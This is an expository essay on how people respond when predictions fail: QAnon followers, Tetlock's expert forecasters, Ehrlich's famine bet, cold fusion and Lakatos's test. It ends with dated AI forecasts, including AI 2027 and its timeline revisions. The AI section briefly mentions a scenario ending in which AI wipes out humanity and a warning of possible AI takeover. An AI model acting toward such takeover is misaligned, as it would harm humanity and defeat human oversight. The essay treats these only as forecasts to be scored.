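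Someone who stops posting may have stopped believing, but she may also be banned, bored, ill, ashamed, posting under another name or still reading without replying. One of the largest QAnon groups on Telegram closed its comments after the inauguration, so for a time even its most enthusiastic members could not post there.

Stausberg and colleagues distinguish disengagement, a decline in people's activity, belief or commitment, from disaffiliation, a decline in the number of adherents. Activity records are better evidence of who is taking part than of who believes. Someone who no longer posts in a QAnon channel but reads it every night may not have left or changed her mind, and someone who posts daily may be there mainly to argue or to see friends.

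To separate the effect of the inauguration from that of the bans, a researcher could select accounts that were still active on 19 January, after Twitter's purge, and follow each for several months. A similar set of pro-Trump accounts with no interest in QAnon would show how many people went quiet because the election was over. The researcher would then need to contact a sample of the silent users and ask what they believed. The Telegram studies counted groups, messages and accounts, but did not follow the same people in this way.

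Without such a study, the estimates from early 2021 are mostly guesses. NPR's *The QAnon ‘storm’ never struck. Some supporters are wavering, others steadfast* (2021) quoted the researcher Travis View, who thought only a "minority" were facing reality and the rest were shifting their expectations. View may have been right, but he had no posts to read from people who quietly left the app on 20 January.

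### When the average rises and nobody believes more

Barker noticed that the average age in new religious movements does not rise by a full year every year, because turnover is high and new members tend to be young. Through the same composition effect, a group's average belief can change as people join and leave, even if no member changes their mind.

Suppose a group has 100 members before the date it has prophesied. Of these, 40 are 90 percent confident in its teaching and 60 are 40 percent confident. When the prophecy fails, everyone loses 10 percentage points of confidence, and then 50 of the less confident members leave.

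| | Confident members | Doubters | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the date | 40 people at 90% | 60 people at 40% | 60% |
| After the failure, before anyone leaves | 40 people at 80% | 60 people at 30% | 50% |
| After 50 doubters leave | 40 people at 80% | 10 people at 30% | 70% |

The last average comes from

(40 × 80 + 10 × 30) ÷ 50 = 70

A researcher who surveyed the group before the date and again afterward would see average confidence rise from 60 to 70 percent. Belief would seem to have grown stronger, although every member had become less sure. The failure lowered the average by ten points, and the departures then raised it by twenty.

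The researcher could discover the mistake without finding anyone who left. The 50 people who stayed had an average of 80 percent in the first survey, because

(40 × 90 + 10 × 40) ÷ 50 = 80

Their own confidence therefore fell from 80 to 70 percent. This check requires a record of who gave each answer, and an anonymous survey would not provide one. It also covers only the people who stayed. The researcher would have to find the leavers to learn whether they had lost, say, 30 points instead of ten.

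The effect can be stronger online, where committed people often write more. Suppose each confident member posts ten times a week and each doubter twice. Before the date, the forum gets 520 posts a week, and the confident members write 77 percent of them. After the 50 doubters leave, it gets 420, and the confident members write 95 percent. The forum would seem more fervent to a reader, even though half the members have left and nobody is posting more.

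Posting was at least as concentrated in Wildon's groups. About 4,600 accounts wrote the vast majority of the posts, so tens of thousands of others could have left with little effect on the conversation.

Migration can also make a new forum look more fervent. Moving from Twitter to Telegram takes some effort, and the people who bother are probably more committed than those who don't. The average QAnon user on Telegram could therefore be more confident than the average user had been on Twitter, even if nobody had become more confident.

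### Who stays

Friends and relatives inside a group give a member reasons to stay that have little to do with a prediction. CREST, a British research center on security threats, lists a spouse, children and a home life in the group among the things that make it harder to leave. But Wright found that when two members formed an exclusive relationship, they tended to leave. A couple can leave together and keep the tie that matters most to them, while a member with friends across the whole group would lose nearly all of them. Ties within the group are therefore good evidence that a member will find it hard to leave, but weaker evidence that she will go on believing.

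Ties outside the group seem to make leaving easier. Wright's respondents often left after their isolation from the outside world broke down, and he and a colleague later concluded that parents' disapproval was the most important factor in their children's departure. Force could have the opposite effect. When parents had their adult children kidnapped for deprogramming, Barker saw many return to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents. Outside ties probably help most when they give members somewhere to go without having to argue first.

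How to interpret the evidence on sacrifice depends on whether people could undo what they did. Young Unificationists gave up promising careers to sell flowers in the street, yet most left within two years. They were mostly well educated and from middle-class families, and could often resume their old lives. So they often fell short of the commitment Festinger and his coauthors required.

The QAnon followers who moved to Dallas had less to return to. In the autumn of 2021 they gathered at Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot in 1963, to see him come back. He did not appear, and a group later called Negative 48 stayed on with Michael Protzman, who kept postponing the date by a few weeks. Ward reports in *The cults that survive even when the prophecy fails* that followers gave Protzman thousands of dollars for food and lodging. Mike Rothschild, who wrote a book about QAnon, told Ward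 that people who had marched around Dallas for months would go on waiting "because what else are you going to do?"

Dissonance, a lack of alternatives and greater initial certainty could each explain why they stayed, as in Martin's group. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare people who had been equally confident beforehand but had made different sacrifices, perhaps because some had no savings to give.

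Long-standing members are less likely to leave than new ones, but this does not prove that their faith has grown stronger over time. If half of a group of 100 recruits have an 80 percent chance of leaving in any year and the other half have a 10 percent chance, about 45 will leave in the first year, and 12 or 13 of the remaining 55 in the second. The yearly rate of leaving falls from 45 to 23 percent because most of the recruits who were likely to leave have already gone, even though nobody has become more loyal. Barker's later research also shows that long membership does not guarantee loyalty, since a large majority of the first generation to grow up in the Unification Church left it.

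Leaders have more to lose by leaving, including status, an audience and sometimes an income. McDonald found that many QAnon influencers who stepped away soon returned and were as active as before. But by the mid-1980s, second-level leaders in the Unification Church and Hare Krishna were openly discontented, and several members of the Unification Church were circulating critical broadsheets. In Missoula, three of the four early defectors had been central to the group. People just below the top see more of how a movement works, and may have enough standing to criticize it.

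A leader can also keep an audience by changing the subject. GhostEzra ran the largest QAnon channel on Telegram, with more than 332,000 subscribers, and according to Wildon had moved from coded antisemitism to explicit Nazi propaganda. The subscribers who remained may have been waiting for the Storm or may have come for the propaganda.

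## Secular forecasters and scientists whose predictions failed

QAnon followers never agreed on how to score a prediction, so an influencer could miss a date and keep his audience. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting expert predictions that could be scored. He asked people who commented on politics and economics for a living to assign probabilities to future events. He collected their answers for about twenty years, compared them with what happened, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

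### Two decades of recorded forecasts

In the basic question of Tetlock's study, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed, for example that a government would grow stronger, grow weaker or stay as it was (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The 284 experts averaged more than 12 years in their specialties and gave 82,361 probability estimates, according to David Epstein's magazine article *The peculiar blindness of experts*, reprinted by A Medley of Potpourri (2019). Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Both figures probably refer to the same answers, since 82,361 estimates at three per question make about 27,500 predictions.

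The experts Tetlock studied barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome the same chance. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. Neither experience nor specialization made experts more accurate, but their way of thinking mattered. Those who combined many smaller ideas and distrusted grand ones forecast better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

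Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds, which the fieldworkers in Missoula and Oak Park could not do. He used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much confidence an expert should lose after a failed forecast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she is 80 percent sure of her view of a country. Her view gives a coup a 90 percent chance, a rival view gives it 30 percent, and no coup occurs. Her confidence should fall to

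(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36 percent

Foxes who had been wrong moved 59 percent of the prescribed distance, and hedgehogs 19 percent. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the book, reports that among experts who had been right, foxes moved 60 percent of the distance and hedgehogs 80 percent. The table applies these averages to the same expert if her first forecast fails and a second one, with the same probabilities, succeeds.

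| | Confidence at the start | After the miss | After the miss and the hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 80% | 36% | 63% |
| Fox | 80% | 54% | 69% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 85% |

The hedgehog ends up surer than she began, although the two results together should have lowered her confidence by 17 points. This happens because she learns more from her successes than from her failures, and it could continue for a whole career. It differs from the belief intensification that Festinger and his coauthors described, because her confidence fell after the failed prediction.

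Some hedgehogs grew more confident right after a failed forecast. But on average, even hedgehogs revised their beliefs toward the evidence, as most people did in the large experiments on corrections.

### Seven defenses

LeCompte lists seven ways Tetlock's experts explained away their failed predictions. Most of these closely resemble ones found in accounts of religious groups.

| Expert's defense | A religious counterpart |
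|---|---|
| The test of the forecast was flawed | War could not begin until Jensen's followers had recruited 144,000 people |
| An unlikely shock from outside intervened | Some force interfered with the divine timetable |
| It almost happened | The Soviet Union launched a nuclear-armed satellite at the predicted moment |
| The forecast was right but the timing was off | Chase added a "season" of three months |
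| Nobody can predict such things | Dorothy Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour |
| It was the right mistake, given the stakes | Jensen and Chase had a duty to warn people |
| It was bad luck | None that is obvious, since a divine plan leaves little to luck |

Tetlock's experts could not easily reinterpret a failed forecast as fulfilled, because he had fixed the possible outcomes in advance. Experts whom nobody holds to account can do so more easily. Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* recounts how American liberals in the early 1980s feared that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet nearly everyone felt vindicated by them. Conservatives said that their pressure had forced the Soviets to transform. In a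 talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

Any of the seven defenses can be true. Some events do nearly happen, and an event correctly given a 70 percent chance will fail to happen three times in ten. One way to tell a valid defense from an excuse is to check whether the forecaster accepts it from other people. Tetlock's experts asked for credit for their own near misses, but hardly any offered it to their rivals. When Tetlock gave everyone partial credit for near misses, he had to make the adjustment implausibly large before the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes.

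Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period and that the long run would prove them right. Collins points out that their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about the long run. Still, long-range forecasts can show some skill. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

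The open-mindedness that helps foxes drop a failed forecast also makes them easier to persuade of a vivid one. When Tetlock had experts judge detailed scenarios for whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 158 percent on average, and the foxes' to 209 percent, because each scenario seemed likelier once they had pictured it.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and a later edition added the 1980s. The famines that struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia in the 1970s killed a few million people. New varieties of wheat and rice, grown with more fertilizer and irrigation, had raised harvests across much of Asia in the Green Revolution.

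In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of any raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the two sides staked $200 on each metal. For example, if a metal's price after inflation fell by 24 percent over ten years, Ehrlich would owe Simon $48, and if it rose by 24 percent, Simon would owe Ehrlich the same amount. World population grew by 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

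He conceded nothing else. In a remark quoted by Meadows, an environmental scientist, he said the bet "doesn't mean anything" and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports on the way down that things are going well so far. His defense here was that the timing was off. According to Ehrlich's website, as quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), the test was also flawed because the metals were never critical indicators, and the scientists had said so at the time.

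The second defense has some merit. Our World in Data looked at each metal in every decade since 1900 and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. Epstein reports that Ehrlich would have won in 62 percent of ten-year periods. One decade of metal prices is therefore weak evidence for either side. Since 1900, however, prices have hardly changed overall, while annual production has risen 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel, which is hard to reconcile with a world running out of metals.

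Simon offered to raise the stakes to $20,000 on any resources Ehrlich preferred. Ehrlich proposed a bet that temperatures would rise, and they had not agreed on terms when Simon died in 1998. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had written *The Population Bomb* with him, admitted that the book's scenarios had been wrong, especially about timing. But they said its most serious flaw was being much too optimistic.

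Ehrlich's career did not suffer. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he received a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. Zero Population Growth, the campaign he helped to found in 1968, is now called Population Connection. *Population Connection’s statement on Paul Ehrlich’s passing* (Nater, 2026) reported his death on 13 March 2026 at the age of 93. That June, Population Connection (2026) printed his view that humanity had not solved the population problem but "financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere".

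Scientists and writers still disagree about Ehrlich. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, wrote that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth had not proved justified and had influenced oppressive policies. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called Ehrlich a "visionary", but Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision had included American help for coercive sterilization in India.

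A famine forecast that covers a decade or two fails gradually, and people can give it up or adjust it without announcing that they have. So Ehrlich's supporters never had a morning like 21 December 1954, when everyone in the room knew that something had to be said.

### Cold fusion

Cold fusion came much closer to failing on a particular date. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, so that the deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode. They said the jar gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain.

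Physicists knew what else to look for. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half the time they also emit a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion therefore requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second

If known fusion reactions had produced the heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported, they would have released nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the cell for long. Both men were in good health, and they reported far fewer neutrons. They proposed that an unknown nuclear process was producing most of the heat.

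Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced in April that they had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because their detector was responding to heat. On 1 May a group from Caltech told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that it had found neither excess heat nor radiation. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy called the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special research program, though it favored modest funding for careful experiments. Utah had put about $5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991.

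Most of the researchers returned to their earlier work. A minority met in Salt Lake City in March 1990 for the first annual conference on cold fusion, and the twenty-sixth conference in the series took place in Japan in 2025. They have had a magazine since 1995 and their own journal since 2007, and they now usually call the subject low-energy nuclear reactions. Pons and Fleischmann moved to a laboratory in France that was funded with Toyota money until 1998. The sociologist Bart Simon called the field "undead science" in a 2002 book.

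Outsiders have re-examined cold fusion several times. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the evidence. They split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real, but most were not convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred. Google paid about 30 researchers to search for cold fusion from 2015, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of it.

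Nobody seems to have surveyed cold fusion researchers before and after the spring of 1989, so we don't know whether those who stayed grew more convinced. Someone who went to the conferences might easily have thought so, but the attendees could have seemed more convinced as a group only because most of the doubters had stopped coming.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such groups without guessing at their motives. In a 1970 essay, he argued that scientists work in research programs. Each program has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members will not give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as those about instruments or unseen objects, that they may change when a prediction fails.

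They have a good reason for this. A prediction follows from the core and the belt together:

core + belt → prediction

If a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be false, but logic alone cannot show which. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. Instead of rejecting Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier rejected the assumption that there was no other planet nearby, and calculated where one would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that place and found Neptune within one degree of it.

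Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, Vulcan, lay close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing the core, Newton's theory of gravity, with general relativity, which also predicted how far starlight bends as it passes the sun.

Le Verrier was as scientific in predicting Vulcan as in predicting Neptune, but astronomers found only Neptune. Lakatos called a research program progressive if its revisions lead to new and unexpected predictions and at least some of those predictions succeed. He called it degenerating if its members only revise their assumptions to fit facts that others have found. A progressive program can survive many failed predictions. The Adventist teaching that Christ entered an inner room in heaven on 22 October 1844 let believers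 keep the date, but it predicted nothing that anyone could observe.

Ehrlich's central claim was that a growing population would outrun its resources, with catastrophic results. After the 1970s, he and his supporters replied that the Green Revolution might only have delayed the famine, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Stanford Professor known for the book ‘The Population Bomb’ dead at 93*. This revision was reasonable at first, since Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, had said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution would give humanity a breathing space of about three decades. But those decades ended around 2000 and the predicted famines still did not come. Food supply per person has increased since the 1980s.

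World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026) credits Ehrlich with seeing that the number of people exposed to hunger would rise as the population quadrupled. But he had predicted mass death, and the number exposed to hunger can rise even while their share of the population falls. Ehrlich would have won a bet on temperature, but this would not have supported his theory over Simon's, because the temperature forecast came from atmospheric physics and a warmer world could still have cheap copper. His program has been degenerating on food and minerals for half a century.

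Cold fusion researchers made at least one revision that Lakatos would have welcomed. To explain why so many laboratories found nothing, they proposed that the heat appears only when the palladium holds about nine deuterium atoms for every ten palladium atoms. This was testable, and some cold fusion groups reported that it held. But in more than thirty years they have not turned it into an experiment that skeptics can repeat on demand. The Google team found it very hard to reach and maintain that level of deuterium, so the hypothesis could still be true, but the difficulty is not evidence for it.

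In 2025 a group led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on the Google project, bombarded palladium with deuterium. They reported that the rate of fusion rose by about 15 percent when they also used an electric current to load the metal with more deuterium. They measured the rate by counting neutrons, the signal that was so weak in 1989. The result came from taking Fleischmann and Pons's claim seriously, but it does not confirm the claim, because this was ordinary fusion and used far more energy than it yielded.

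Lakatos set no deadline after which scientists must abandon a degenerating program, and Paul Feyerabend objected that a test without a deadline rules nothing out. Lakatos answered that scientists may stay with such a program as long as they admit its poor record, but that journal editors and funders may turn them down. Scientists have treated cold fusion roughly this way, although in 2023 an American government agency gave eight teams $10 million to study it again.

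### Whether science makes a difference

The speed with which chemists left cold fusion does not show that scientists handle failure better than believers do. Most of these chemists had believed in it for a few weeks at most and had risked only a little laboratory time. Like the newcomer who walked out of Dorothy Martin's house, they did not meet Festinger's condition of commitment. The two men who had staked their reputations on the claim kept working on it, as Martin and the Laugheads kept listening for messages.

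The Georgia Tech group is a better example. It publicly announced a result, then retracted it within days after finding a fault in a detector. But a specific fault like that is easier to admit than a fault in one's whole view of a subject.

Rivals outside the group quickly caught errors in the cold fusion work, but Ehrlich and Simon were rivals for years and both held to their views, according to a passage by Epstein reprinted in Hot Air's *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019). Epstein says Ehrlich missed the importance of innovation, while Simon took cleaner air and water as proof of his theory, although regulations that Ehrlich had pressed for were partly responsible. The historian Paul Sabin told CAI (2014), a public radio station, that he wonders whether the bet helped push environmental debate to its extremes.

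An experiment published in 1989 by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger suggests why rivals sometimes help. People who expected to justify their opinions to a stranger whose views they did not know thought more self-critically if they had not yet stated a position. Those who had already stated one mostly thought up reasons why they were right. If scientists respond the same way, criticism most helps those who have not yet taken sides, and most chemists had not taken sides in April 1989.

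Public records have a similar limit. Tetlock's experts knew he was keeping their forecasts, yet many still remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had. A record lets other people correct the experts, but only if someone checks it. LeCompte notes that the experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident, so audiences were evidently not checking. Regular scoring may do more. In a later four-year forecasting tournament, people who often revised their forecasts were more accurate and improved over time, although these were volunteers who chose to be scored.

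It is easier to abandon a failed prediction with a career to fall back on, as the chemists of 1989 had. Ehrlich had one too. His reputation in biology was secure, and he taught at Stanford until 2016. He could have disowned the famine forecast without losing his job, but he never did. He risked losing his standing as a prophet of overpopulation, which no post in butterfly research could replace.

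Some of the best evidence on how scientific fields change comes from a 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin of the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those specialties, while outsiders published about 8 percent more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Part of what looks like scientists changing their minds is therefore a change in who works in the field.

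## Dated AI forecasts and how their authors revised them

A forecast that AI will win a mathematics medal by 2030 eventually falls due. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are mostly probabilities for the rest of the century, and a few quiet years hardly test them. Suppose that in mid-2023 a forecaster saw a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, with the same risk every year. By her own reckoning, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one was

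0.8^(3.5/77) ≈ 99 percent

Someone who put the risk at a tenth of a percent would also have expected no catastrophe in those years, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about who is right. The record so far therefore mainly concerns forecasts of what AI can do by a given year. A few people have also given early dates for a catastrophe, and at least one of those dates has passed.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

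Around 2000, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to cause human extinction before long. He also thought that before 2010 his own team could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Neither prediction came true. Within a few years he considered AI the greater danger, and by 2022 he thought AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone.

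Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, used these misses to argue that people should be wary of adopting Yudkowsky's risk estimates. He called Yudkowsky's record on technological risk fairly mixed at best and thought Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views too confidently.

Several people who replied to Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about what followed from it. Some argued that even if his probabilities for his boldest claims were twice as high as they should be, he might be unusually good at spotting problems worth thinking about. He would do badly in a forecasting contest, but somebody deciding which research to fund mostly needs to know which problems those are. Others answered that this makes him an original thinker but gives no reason to copy his probabilities. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either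 drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Garfinkel's examples were predictions that had gone wrong, so they show that Yudkowsky has made bad misses but not how often he makes them.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his group is the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

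The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, and not their median, the date by which they saw an even chance of AGI. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees a 70 percent chance that AGI will come later, and her median falls in 2029.

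Scott Alexander, a co-author, disclosed in Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working, and that the others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". More people read the title than the caveat, though, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between the year in the title and their medians.

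### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland had been recording their medians for years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows Kokotajlo's median falling from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024. The table continues from the month they published the scenario. Its April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

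| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo accepted an argument about the gap between test scores and real work; Lifland's models pointed to 2027 or 2028 for superhuman coding, and he added time in case they were wrong |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected errors in the model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
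| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were running behind the scenario; a new model gave later dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished version of the new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected |

In the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for AGI back by about two and a half years. He had expected AGI in roughly three years and now expected it in nearly five. Several newspapers overstated the change because they compared the mode of his old forecast with the median of his new one.

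Kokotajlo and Lifland then reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Much of the change came from two revised estimates. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. Kokotajlo had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but now thought it doubled every 4. He also reduced the task length required for an Automated Coder, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

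A simplified calculation shows how much these numbers matter. Models could then manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that reliability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). With 2,000 working hours in a year, the time left is

old assumptions: log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.5) × 5.5 ≈ 66 months

new assumptions: log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) × 4 ≈ 42 months

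That gives late 2031 or late 2029. About 18 of the 24 months between those dates come from the faster doubling, for which Kokotajlo had new measurements, and about 6 come from the lower bar, which was a judgment call. His actual dates were earlier because the doublings speed up in his model.

In August the team tried a different starting point, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI had sped programmers up by only 4 percent, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives 2030.

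Two other methods, based on task length and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. It also acknowledged that the forecasters might have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Brendan Halstead, a newer member, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

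The team also graded the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. By August their estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included. One critic objected that the figure relied on test scores and data centers, while the speed-up in AI companies' own research, which drives the scenario, was 17 percent of what was predicted. The team replied in part that it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. It conceded that China's government had not pooled the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted, and that its least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI.

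The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### The November 2026 update

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and about 29 since October 2025. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI itself, but labeled this figure a guess. The public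 version leaves out the evidence that more computing power could not explain the speed-up.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

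All of the update's authors now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. In August, Kokotajlo had made the earliest forecast among them, giving even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI, which they define as AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work, would arrive before 2028. Ten months earlier, Lifland's median for AGI had been 2035.

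Lifland and colleagues projected the trend forward in several ways. The simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These methods agree partly because most of them start from METR's report or from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues were still working out why their model had missed, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

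In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the reactions, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting and others should have made the same change months earlier. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Christiano gave a timeframe for catastrophe but warned only that it could happen, so a peaceful 2027 would count against his warning without refuting it.

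Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. It also noted that Anthropic had been unclear about how likely it thought the prediction was. Some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50 percent and others do not, which will make the result harder to judge.

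Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project changed direction at about the same times as its members did. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that, of the individuals it tracked, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier in 2025. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A forecaster who has already taken account of her evidence should not be able to predict which way she will move next, so long runs in one direction can mean that people are reacting too slowly. These forecasters also read the same test results and each other's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

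### The 2022 tournament

Most of these forecasters chose their own questions and graded themselves, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave all 169 participants the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's two groups as experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

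By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's results on well-known tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
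| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
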